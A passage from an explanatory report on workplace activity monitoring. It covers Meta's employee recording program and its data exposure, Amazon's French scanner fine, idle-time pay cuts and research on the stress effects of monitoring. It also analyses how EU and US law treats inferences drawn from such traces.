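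The software also recorded people who did not have it installed. If someone in Dublin messaged a colleague in California, the colleague's computer could record the message. Meta acknowledged this in a document for staff, but said its focus was on how people used computers, not on what was on their screens. The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) points out that the same would apply to emails from European customers. The Irish data protection regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June.

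One employee used Anthropic's AI model Claude to analyse the program's log files, and other employees reproduced the results. The employee found that Meta had attached MCI to its existing security software. This gave MCI access to changes in employees' code, the web addresses they visited, the times their computers slept and woke, and anything they copied and pasted. According to the analysis, MCI stored this information unencrypted. The employee argued that such records could teach an AI system how to operate a menu, and also which document to open and what to do next. Meta called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the details.

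Meta told staff that it "dissociated" the data from information identifying each employee, and therefore couldn't find or delete one person's records on request. But Lermen and colleagues' experiment with forum users suggests that removing a name from a private message does little to hide who sent it if the message mentions the sender's project, manager or family.

### The petition and the pause button

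A petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures by the time Meta offered its first concessions in June, and later passed 1,800. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* that the concessions let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. Meta would also allow full opt-outs for remote workers with limited bandwidth, employees who regularly handled sensitive information, and those who could not easily keep a laptop plugged in.

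Employees could pause the recording, but they had to anticipate sensitive moments. They could pause it before opening a tax return, but could not know that a colleague was about to send a message about an illness. The sender had even less control, particularly if they worked outside the United States.

Meta's executives gave different reasons for the change. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in the AI division, told staff that the company had heard their concerns about personal data, battery life and control. Bosworth later told an interviewer that Meta had added opt-outs because the data were too repetitive. A model learns little more from a thousand recordings of the same routine task than from a few. If Bosworth was right, Meta might have learned as much from a smaller group of volunteers doing a wider range of work.

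### Records open to the whole company

On 18 June Meta discovered that employees without permission could reach some of the MCI data. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* that engineers restricted access within four hours, but the first fix failed. On 22 June an engineer warned colleagues that databases of MCI data were still open to everyone at Meta, and the company paused the programme. According to another Reuters report, carried by MyJoyOnline, the software was still recording that afternoon because the pause took time to reach every computer.

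An internal document listed the exposed data as prompts typed into AI systems, transcriptions, private conversations, sensitivity ratings and "people & performance data". One employee wrote that they and thousands of colleagues had opened tax and medical records on their work computers. Nobody has confirmed that the exposed files included such records.

Meta said at the time that it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. In an interview filmed in late June, Bosworth said that a researcher had put a processed version of the data in the wrong place, and that there had been no breach by outsiders. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports that Bosworth called the original data "quite secure" and said only a few people could reach it, but any such restriction did not protect the processed copy.

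The cursor positions were probably the least revealing part of the collection. The experiments on age, sex and stress found that they support only weak guesses about a person, whereas anyone can understand a private conversation without a model. Meta could have reduced the harm from a leak by discarding typed text and screenshots, but this would have made the recordings less useful for training, because an agent has to know what is on the screen to learn why someone clicked there.

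### What is documented about Meta's use of the data

The access control failure is well documented, since Meta confirmed that the data had ended up in the wrong place. Press coverage contains no documented case of Meta using MCI data in a performance review. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told staff that nobody was using the data for surveillance or to track performance.

The "people & performance data" in the exposed files do not contradict Zuckerberg, because a monitored computer would have recorded a manager writing a review whether or not anyone used recordings to write reviews. Still, the exposure undermined any assurance about use, because a promise by the AI team not to judge people by their traces offers little protection if every manager in the company can open the files.

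Workers' fear of being replaced is harder to assess. Agents trained on the data are very unlikely to have caused the 8,000 job cuts, because Meta confirmed the cuts in the same week it announced the programme. The recordings could still help Meta automate work later, which was close to their stated purpose. It would be difficult to prove that the recordings had led to someone losing their job, because Meta trains its models on many kinds of data and was also cutting jobs to fund its spending on AI.

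Kasriel said Meta had already collected enough data to judge the tool's long-term value, according to Outlook Business. The company has not said what it did with the data or whether it trained any models on them. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended the programme rather than cancelled it, and that taking part would be optional if it returned. Employees would then have the choice they had asked for in April, but not control over the recordings Meta already had.

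### Amazon's scanners in France

Amazon's warehouse employees in France carry handheld scanners that identify them and give them instructions. According to the law firm BCLP (2024), Amazon also used the scanners to continuously collect data on employees' activity, which it analysed in detail. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, objected to three of the resulting measures.

One measure, which Amazon called "Stow Machine Gun", flagged employees who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Scanning that fast could mean the employee had not checked the item properly. Another measure flagged scanners that had been idle for at least ten minutes, and the last recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

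The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million in December 2023. Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reports that the CNIL considered the measures of inactivity illegal and the measure of scanning speed excessive. The regulator was particularly concerned that such precise timing could force people to justify every short break. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and statistics on every employee.

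Amazon said the findings were "factually incorrect" and appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, according to Silicon UK's *Amazon Challenges £28m French Fine Over Worker Monitoring*. The court agreed with Amazon in part. It reversed the CNIL's findings on the three scanner measures and cut the fine from €32 million to €15 million, PPC Land reports. The CNIL's original decision had also cited rules on informing people and keeping data secure, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Employee monitoring* (2024).

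The court ruled on whether Amazon could lawfully use the measures, not on how well they measure work. The idle-time measures have the same weakness as the timers in the American warehouses, because they record a gap but not its cause.

The speed measure has a better justification than the idle-time measures, because scanning an item too quickly may itself be a mistake. Amazon could test this by checking whether items scanned within 1.25 seconds of the previous one are misplaced more often than others. The idle-time measures would be harder to test, because Amazon would first need a record of why each scanner had stopped.

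### Idle time and lost pay

Software that monitors office workers often counts time without typing or mouse movement as time not worked. *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*, a New York Times investigation (Kantor and Sundaram, 2022), described employers that tied pay to such measures. One paid Carol Kraemer, a finance executive, only for minutes when the software detected active work. The software did not count time she spent reading printed documents, doing calculations on paper or thinking, unless someone approved that time separately.

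At UnitedHealth Group, the US health insurer, low keyboard activity could reduce an employee's pay or bonus. Kantor and Sundaram reported that the company's monitoring software marked social workers as idle while they counselled patients in drug treatment centres.

If a social worker spends five hours of an eight-hour day with patients and three writing notes, software that counts only keyboard time would rate that person active for 38% of the day. At $30 an hour, pay based on active time would be $90 instead of $240. A colleague who avoided patients and spent all day answering email could score 100%.

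An employer could correct the error by adding appointments from the social worker's calendar, but that would mean collecting more data, some of it about patients. Or it could stop using keyboard time to set pay, and judge the work by whether patients received their appointments and the notes were complete. That would require less monitoring and measure the job more directly.

These reported cases show that an employer can use a trace to reduce someone's pay without predicting anything about their character. The employer needs only a timer and a rule about what counts as work. The cases do not show how many employers reduce pay this way.

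### Simulated typing at Wells Fargo

In June 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management business. The bank had investigated allegations that they simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. It disclosed the reason in filings with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers.

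People can fake activity with a "mouse jiggler", a device or program that moves the cursor, or with software that simulates key presses. These tools work only if an employer treats an active computer as evidence that the employee is working. To detect fake activity, the employer has to analyse the pattern of movement or search the computer for the tool, so a crude measure of activity can lead to closer monitoring.

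Wells Fargo accused its employees of deception rather than idleness, and deception can be a reason for dismissal even when the work is finished. The reported reason does not show whether they had neglected clients, missed deadlines or done less than their colleagues. Some people use jigglers to stop a screen from locking while they read, so an employer that finds one would still need to find out why it was there.

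### Data sent to outside companies

Meta's data leaked within the company. Commercial monitoring software can send information outside the employer, because the supplier usually runs the system and may use other companies' services. Researchers from Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley investigated nine platforms and found the 121 transfers that Fortune reported, an average of about 13 per platform.

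The risk depends on what the platform sends and who receives it. A company that hosts the supplier's database has to store worker data to provide the service. An advertising or analytics company has a less obvious need for a worker's name or the pages they visit, and may be able to combine this data with information from elsewhere. The total of 121 is not a count of affected workers, and a transfer does not prove that the recipient misused the data.

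An employer may keep its promise not to sell traces while using software that passes some of them on. This weakens a common defence of monitoring, that the data will stay with the employer. To check, the employer would have to examine the program's network traffic as well as the supplier's privacy policy. Workers can rarely do this themselves because the employer controls the software and the computer it runs on.

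### How common monitoring is

Estimates of how many workers are monitored differ widely because surveys ask about different things. In the 2024 US survey mentioned earlier, 69% of workers reported some monitoring. In Britain, a survey for the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found in 2023 that 19% of people believed an employer had monitored them. A list of examples, such as cameras and location tracking, may remind people of practices they would not think of when asked a general question. Neither survey can count monitoring that workers did not notice.

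Managers are more likely than workers to know what software their company uses. The OECD study *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers automatically, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These tools include software that only assigns shifts, so the percentages don't measure how many firms record keystrokes or cursor movements.

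### Effects on stress and performance

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) provide the best summary of the effects, combining 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. Counterproductive work behaviour is behaviour that harms the employer, such as deliberately working slowly. The table gives the average correlations. The final column compares one monitored and one unmonitored person picked at random, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that half of all workers are monitored.

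| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Comparison of the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 | The monitored person is more stressed about 56% of the time |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | The monitored person is less satisfied about 56% of the time |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | The monitored person does more of it about 55% of the time |
| Performance | −0.01 | Either person is about equally likely to perform better |

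A difference of 56% to 44% is small for any one worker, though it could matter across a large workforce. Some of it may have causes other than monitoring. For example, call centres monitor their staff heavily, but answering complaints all day would be stressful even without monitoring. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to be monitored, but many have used short tasks with no real job at stake.

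In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined data from 94 samples, covering 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and every form of it was associated with more stress. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive. Explaining a system to staff may therefore make it more acceptable without making it less stressful.

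An average near zero can include some systems that work and others that backfire. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied one that worked, software introduced at 392 US restaurants to detect theft by staff from sales records. Theft fell, and sales rose by about 7%. The restaurants introduced the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those that already had it with those that did not. Sales also measure a restaurant's output much better than keyboard activity measures an office worker's.

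The effects of monitoring can fade, as Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) found in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*. Hospitals used electronic badges to record whether staff cleaned their hands when they entered or left a patient's room. Compliance rose considerably at first but later declined, and it fell below its original level when the monitoring stopped. Staff may have come to treat hand-washing as something they did for the monitoring system, but the compliance data cannot confirm this.

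The restaurants and hospitals measured specific acts that clearly mattered to the employer. General activity scores are less closely linked to anything useful, so there is less reason to expect that tracking them would improve results. Neither study tested recording cursor movements in an office, so an employer cannot assume that such software would produce the same gains.

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Schlund and Zitek asked people to generate ideas while either a person or an AI system supposedly monitored them. In two experiments, with 157 and 117 participants, those under AI monitoring performed worse and criticised the monitoring more than those under human monitoring. Both groups were monitored, so the experiments show the effect of replacing a human observer with software rather than the effect of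 monitoring itself.

In another experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre. Participants objected less to AI monitoring when its purpose was to help them improve than when it was to evaluate them. Because the job was imaginary, the experiment cannot show how people would react after months of real monitoring, particularly if their employer later began using the same records to set their pay.

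## Whether the law reaches inferences

European Union law can protect an inference about a person's health, religion or sexuality as strictly as a direct statement, even if the inference is wrong. The EU also bans employers from using AI to infer emotions from typing or other movements. The ban doesn't cover timers that count idle minutes, the kind of measure employers have used to cut pay, because they don't infer emotions. Several US states protect inferences about consumers, but most of their privacy laws exclude employees.

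### Inferred facts in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires an organisation to have a legal ground for using information about an identifiable person. For ordinary data, that ground can be the organisation's legitimate interests. Article 9 sets a stricter rule for special category data, which include data revealing someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs or union membership, and data on their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Organisations may not use these data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

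In August 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that Article 9 also covers facts a reader has to deduce. In Case C-184/20, a Lithuanian ethics commission published officials' declarations of private interests online, as the law there provided, including the names of their spouses or partners. A name is not sensitive by itself, but if a man's declaration names another man as his partner, readers can deduce his sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such a declaration was a use of special category data.

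Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, was closer to commercial tracking because Meta collected data on what Facebook users did on other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. The Court held that Article 9 applies if this data reveals something sensitive, as a visit to a gay dating site might, even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. The Court also held that Article 9 covers a whole set of data if at least one item is sensitive and the company collects the items together and cannot separate them during collection.

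A wrong inference therefore counts. If a shop's software labels a customer as having Parkinson's disease, the label is health data even if the customer is healthy. Without this rule, people wrongly flagged by a model would have less protection than those flagged correctly, and when an illness is uncommon, wrong flags can easily outnumber correct ones.

The Court has not said how weak a clue can be and still count as special category data. In case C-21/23, decided in October 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data about the customer even though the medicines may be for someone else, because a certain degree of probability was enough. Regular Friday stops at a mosque would probably meet that standard. A cursor log is a harder case, because it reveals nothing about health until someone runs a model on it. The model's output would be health data, but if the raw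 log also counted because someone might analyse it, almost every trace would be special category data, as Solove warned.

Age, sex and personality are not on the Article 9 list. Biometric data are on it only when an organisation uses them to identify a person uniquely. The same key timings can therefore be special category data in a login system and ordinary data in a model that estimates the typist's age.

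Article 22 of the GDPR also generally gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An activity score that automatically sets someone's pay might fall under the same rule, but probably not if a manager genuinely reviews each score before deciding.

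### Consent given to an employer

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, doubted that employees can usually do this, because they depend on their employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. The people Chowdhary and colleagues interviewed about an imaginary wellbeing app gave similar reasons.

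The Board accepts an employee's consent only in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. Its example is a film crew working in one part of an office. Employees who do not want to appear can sit at equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

Employers do not need consent for most ordinary monitoring because they can rely on other grounds, such as a legal duty to record working hours or a legitimate interest in security. Those grounds are not enough for special category data. An employer that wanted to infer illness from typing would also need an Article 9 exception, such as one for duties under employment law or for occupational medicine, and few employers could show that either required them to analyse typing. The doubt about consent therefore protects workers more from inferences about their health than from idle timers.

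### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A draft that leaked earlier that month would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal.

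It kept a narrower definition of personal data. Information would be personal data for an organisation only if that organisation had a means of identifying the person that it was reasonably likely to use. noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group that analysed the draft, objected that protection would then depend on who held the data, and that a later recipient's ability to identify someone would not matter.

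That objection is strongest for location histories. A data broker could say that it could not name the people behind its advertising IDs, and then sell their location histories to a buyer who could. The broker might struggle to convince a court, since Thees and colleagues' AI agents identified people by name from their homes and workplaces for a few dollars each. A website operator with four seconds of cursor movement from an unknown visitor would have a better case that it could not identify the person.

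The member states rejected the new definition and kept the existing one in their negotiating position, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU announced their position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It would also let organisations use sensitive data for training AI models and for biometric verification, subject to safeguards.

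EU law generally requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads information on a visitor's device, unless this is necessary for the service. The member states also want to exempt audience measurement. A site owner who uses a session-recording script might claim that exemption, although replaying one person's visit goes well beyond counting visitors. Whether the claim would succeed depends on the final wording.

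None of this was law by late October, because the European Parliament had not yet agreed its position and negotiations between the institutions could not begin. The Omnibus was still only a plan in mid-November, when Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reported on a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used the GDPR's right of access to obtain their data and defend their rights as workers. Workers cannot challenge an inference they do not know about, and the Commission's proposal would make it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider abusive.

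### The ban on inferring emotions at work

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

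In *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. The Act defines such data more broadly than the GDPR does, so the data do not have to identify anyone. The guidelines mention typing, walking, eye tracking and heartbeats. They give inferring emotions from the way someone types as an example of what the ban covers, but the ban does not cover inferring emotions from the words typed.

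Cursor movement does not appear in the examples, but it probably counts, because the guidelines include the distinctive movements and motor skills people show as they perform a task. Software that guessed an employee's mood from the places they visited would probably fall outside the ban, because a list of places does not measure how someone's body moves.

A court could disagree with the Commission's view that the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data. The text of the ban refers to AI systems that "infer emotions" and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes this limit from a definition elsewhere in the Act, for consistency. Its guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the Court of Justice has the final say. If the Court rejected this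 limit, the ban would also cover emotions inferred from an employee's emails or location.

Under the guidelines, "workplace" includes home offices and vehicles, and the ban also protects job applicants and the self-employed. It does not protect customers. An online shop can infer a visitor's emotions from their typing and choose advertisements accordingly without breaking the ban, although the Act classes such a system as high-risk and data protection law still applies. The ban covers work and education because of the imbalance of power there, which is also the labour researchers' main concern.

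The ban applies regardless of how accurate a system is. The general stress model that Naegelin and colleagues tested on office workers barely did better than guessing, but an employer who used it would still break the law. The Act's preamble lists the doubtful science behind emotion recognition among its reasons for concern, along with intrusiveness and the risk of discrimination.

Another ban in the Act applies everywhere, not only at work. It forbids AI systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A headset maker could not use its customers' pupils to guess their sexual orientation, though such guesses would probably be unreliable in ordinary use. The list omits age, sex, personality and health, so the ban does not stop anyone from detecting Parkinson's disease from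 mouse movements, one of the few cursor inferences with good evidence. The main protection against that in the EU is the GDPR's rules on health data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act does not ban can still be unlawful under the GDPR.

### A stress score, a fatigue alarm and an idle timer

An employer that calculated stress scores from its employees' typing would almost certainly break the emotion ban. The Commission reads the medical exception as covering only certified medical devices used for treatment. It says that neither general stress monitoring at work nor a system meant to detect burnout or depression qualifies. The safety exception protects life and health but not property, so an employer could not use it to justify monitoring employees for nervousness to catch thieves. It could cover monitoring a worker who handles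 dangerous machinery or chemicals, if stress or poor concentration created a specific danger. Even then, the employer could not use the data to judge the worker's performance.

The ETH Zurich researchers hope for an app that would show the score only to the worker, and its legality is harder to judge. The Commission would allow a call centre to train employees with software that reads their emotions, provided the results never reach the human resources department or affect their jobs. A private stress app has the same safeguard. But the Commission also says in its guidelines that using emotion recognition to assess employees' wellbeing is prohibited, and it mentions no exception for private results, so a developer who relied on the call-centre example would be taking a risk.

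The emotion ban does not cover a fatigue alarm for drivers because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, and not as an emotion. The alarm therefore does not need the safety exception, and the exception's limits on secondary use do not apply to it. If an employer used the alarms to discipline tired drivers, the ban would not prevent this, and the drivers would have to turn to data protection or employment law. If the camera also judged whether the driver was angry, that part of the system would fall under the ban.

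Counting idle time is probably lawful under the ban too. The guidelines give no example of it, but they allow a university to track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, as long as the software does not infer emotions. Counting minutes without a key press does not infer emotions either, and a simple timer may not even be an AI system. The practice could become unlawful if the software described an idle employee as bored, because the guidelines treat boredom as something an employer may not measure.

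The GDPR still applies to the idle count, but the protection it offers is uncertain because France's highest administrative court sided with Amazon over its measures of idle time.

### Limits for platform workers

The EU's strictest rules on inferences about workers apply to people who get work through digital platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

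- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process data on private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or bargaining collectively
- infer ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, beliefs, disability, health, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation
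- identify a worker by comparing their biometric data with a database

These limits apply to any personal data, so they fill several gaps in the AI Act's bans. A platform could not infer a courier's religion from stops at a mosque or their illness from visits to a clinic. It also could not feed workers' messages or locations into a model that predicts which of them will organise. The rule on predictions might cover a map of the districts where couriers are most likely to unionise, if the platform used personal data to make it.

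The fatigue alarm's legality is less certain under the Directive. Article 7 forbids inferring a worker's state of health and has no safety exception. If tiredness counted as part of someone's health or psychological state, a ride-hailing app might break the Directive by warning drivers that they were too tired to continue. A court would have to decide, because the AI Act's distinction between fatigue and emotion does not settle what the Directive means.

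The Directive protects employees and self-employed people only if they work through a platform, so it excludes most workers. Article 7 would not protect an ordinary warehouse employee whose scanner times every pause, even if the employer's software managed them much as an app manages a courier.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of it, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some countries will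 use the new laws to weaken existing protection.

The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into national law. A courier in France can still rely on the GDPR and the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions, which apply directly. But the courier cannot sue a platform solely for breaking Article 7, for example by predicting who will join a union.

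### State privacy laws in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's orders bind individual location brokers, but general privacy laws for companies come mostly from the states. California's Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, such as their preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or abilities. In March 2022 the state's attorney general concluded in an opinion that consumers who ask for their data are entitled to these inferences, including those the business generated itself. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the method it used to draw the inferences.

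Colorado's privacy rules treat precise location data as sensitive when a company uses them to infer that someone visited a mosque and, from that, the person's religion. The company then generally needs consent. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from data unrelated to health, including by machine learning. A website that used cursor movement to identify visitors with Parkinson's disease would need a basis under that law, such as consent.

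California's law has also covered employees, job applicants and contractors since January 2023. Most other states' general privacy laws exclude people acting as employees, and so does Washington's health law. Someone in Virginia has rights over a profile that an online shop builds from their browsing, but not over one that their employer builds from their typing. Illinois's biometric privacy law protects employees and allows them to sue, but it covers only a fixed list of identifiers, such as fingerprints and scans of the iris or face. The list does not include logs of key timings or gaze coordinates.

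Laws on workplace monitoring mostly require notice. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers to tell new employees in writing if they monitor email, internet use or phone calls, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. An employer that gives notice can still infer what it likes from the records, within the limits of other laws such as those against discrimination. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

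California has gone further than most states because its privacy regulator has issued rules under the existing law. Since January 2026, these rules have required businesses to assess the risks before using automated systems to infer traits such as an employee's performance, health or reliability from systematic observation. This resembles the advance justification Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed, but businesses do not have to prove to the worker that an inference is reasonable. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated systems to make important decisions about people, including hiring and firing, with little human involvement must also explain this to them in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

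### Police searches of location records

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court decided when the Constitution protects location records from the police. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to search its records for every phone near a place at a particular time. Google first gave them records, with no names attached, of phones within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Officers narrowed the list and received two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the area. They then obtained the identities of three people, including Okello Chatrie.

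On 29 June 2026 the Court held that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The vote was 6–3 (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*). The Court had reached the same conclusion in *Carpenter* (2018) about records of the phone masts a person's phone had used. The Google data in Chatrie's case were more detailed. They located a phone to within about 20 metres, averaged 720 points a day compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could suggest which floor of a building the phone was on.

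The government argued that obtaining two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Court replied that even short-term monitoring can reveal a great deal about someone's family, politics, religion or sex life, and that the protection does not depend on how much data police obtain. The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google keep the data. The Court rejected this too, partly because phones are indispensable in modern life and Google had repeatedly prompted users to switch on the service.

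Crocker and Lynch (2026), in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The police can still obtain location histories, but they generally need a valid warrant. The protection applies as soon as they acquire the data, before anyone infers anything from it. Protecting a few seconds of cursor movement at that stage would be harder to justify.

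The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so the ruling does not stop an app, a broker or a private employer from collecting the same trace. The case did not involve data that an agency had bought, so it did not settle whether police can avoid the need for a warrant by paying a broker. That question matters because government agencies already use advertising data to track people.

### Collection, inference and decision

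The rules differ in whether they cover collecting a trace, drawing an inference from it or acting on the result. The table gives their main effects and omits many exceptions.

| Law | Collection | Inference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Requires a legal ground and limits data to what is necessary | Restricts inferences about health, beliefs and other special categories, but treats age and sex as ordinary data | Restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects |
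| AI Act bans | Do not limit it | Ban inferring emotions at work and some sensitive traits anywhere, if the data are biometric | Do not limit decisions based on idle time or fatigue |
| Platform Work Directive | Bans collection outside work | Bans inferences about emotions, health, union membership and other sensitive traits | Gives workers a right to human review of important decisions |
| California | Requires notice | Lets people see inferences and requires risk assessments for some | Requires notice and, with exceptions, an opt-out from 2027 |
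| Most other state privacy laws | Cover consumers, not employees | Some treat sensitive inferences as sensitive data | Many let consumers opt out of profiling for serious decisions |
| *Chatrie* | Generally requires police to have a warrant | Does not limit it | Does not limit it |

The Directive includes a right to human review, which The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) describes, and a right to contest decisions that affect working conditions. A courier could use the right to contest to challenge a poor score even if the platform had inferred nothing sensitive. Office workers in the EU have a similar right only when a decision is fully automated, and those in most US states have no such right under general privacy law.

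The biggest gap in the law therefore concerns ordinary employers that collect activity data openly, infer nothing sensitive and have a manager approve the result. The GDPR comes closest to covering them, because it requires personal data to be accurate and monitoring to be proportionate. But a record of ten minutes without typing is accurate even if the employee spent those minutes counselling a patient.
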